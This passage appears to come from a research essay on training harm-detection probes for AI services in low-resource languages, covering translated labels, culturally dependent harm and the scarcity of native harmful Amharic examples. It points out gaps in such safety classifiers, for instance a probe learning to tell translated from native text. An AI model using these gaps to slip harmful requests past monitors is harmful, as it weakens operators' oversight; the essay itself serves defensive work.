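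Copying labels is also risky when harm depends on local circumstances. Asking who attended a separatist rally may be ordinary journalism in one country and put people at risk of arrest in another. Kumar and colleagues asked people to label both the English text and its translation, and the majority labels almost always agreed. This is good evidence that the translations kept the meaning, but weaker evidence that the English labels suit local users, because the same people judged both versions together. Anthropic's practice of translating generated examples and keeping their labels has the same limitation.

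In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested models on translations into five Indian languages and called translated benchmarks a necessary but insufficient step. Translated training data also seems necessary but insufficient.

### The missing native traffic

None of these studies trains a harm probe on native user traffic in a low-resource language. Kumar and colleagues use real conversations but exclude such languages because the models available to translate and label the text aren't good enough. Rakuten's probes ran on real Japanese messages, but they detect personal data rather than harm, and Japanese has far more online text than Swahili or Amharic.

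Harmful examples are especially hard to collect in a language with few users. If a service has 5,000 Amharic conversations a month and 0.1% are harmful, labellers who read every conversation would need more than six months to find 32 harmful ones, the largest number per class that Aziz and colleagues used for calibration.

Harmless Amharic conversations are much easier to collect than attacks, and the operator can use them to set the probe's threshold. Training the probe on them together with translated attacks is riskier, because it could learn to tell translated text from native writing. To prevent this, the operator could add translated harmless prompts and ask native speakers to write both attacks and hard negatives. The test set should also contain native text in both classes.
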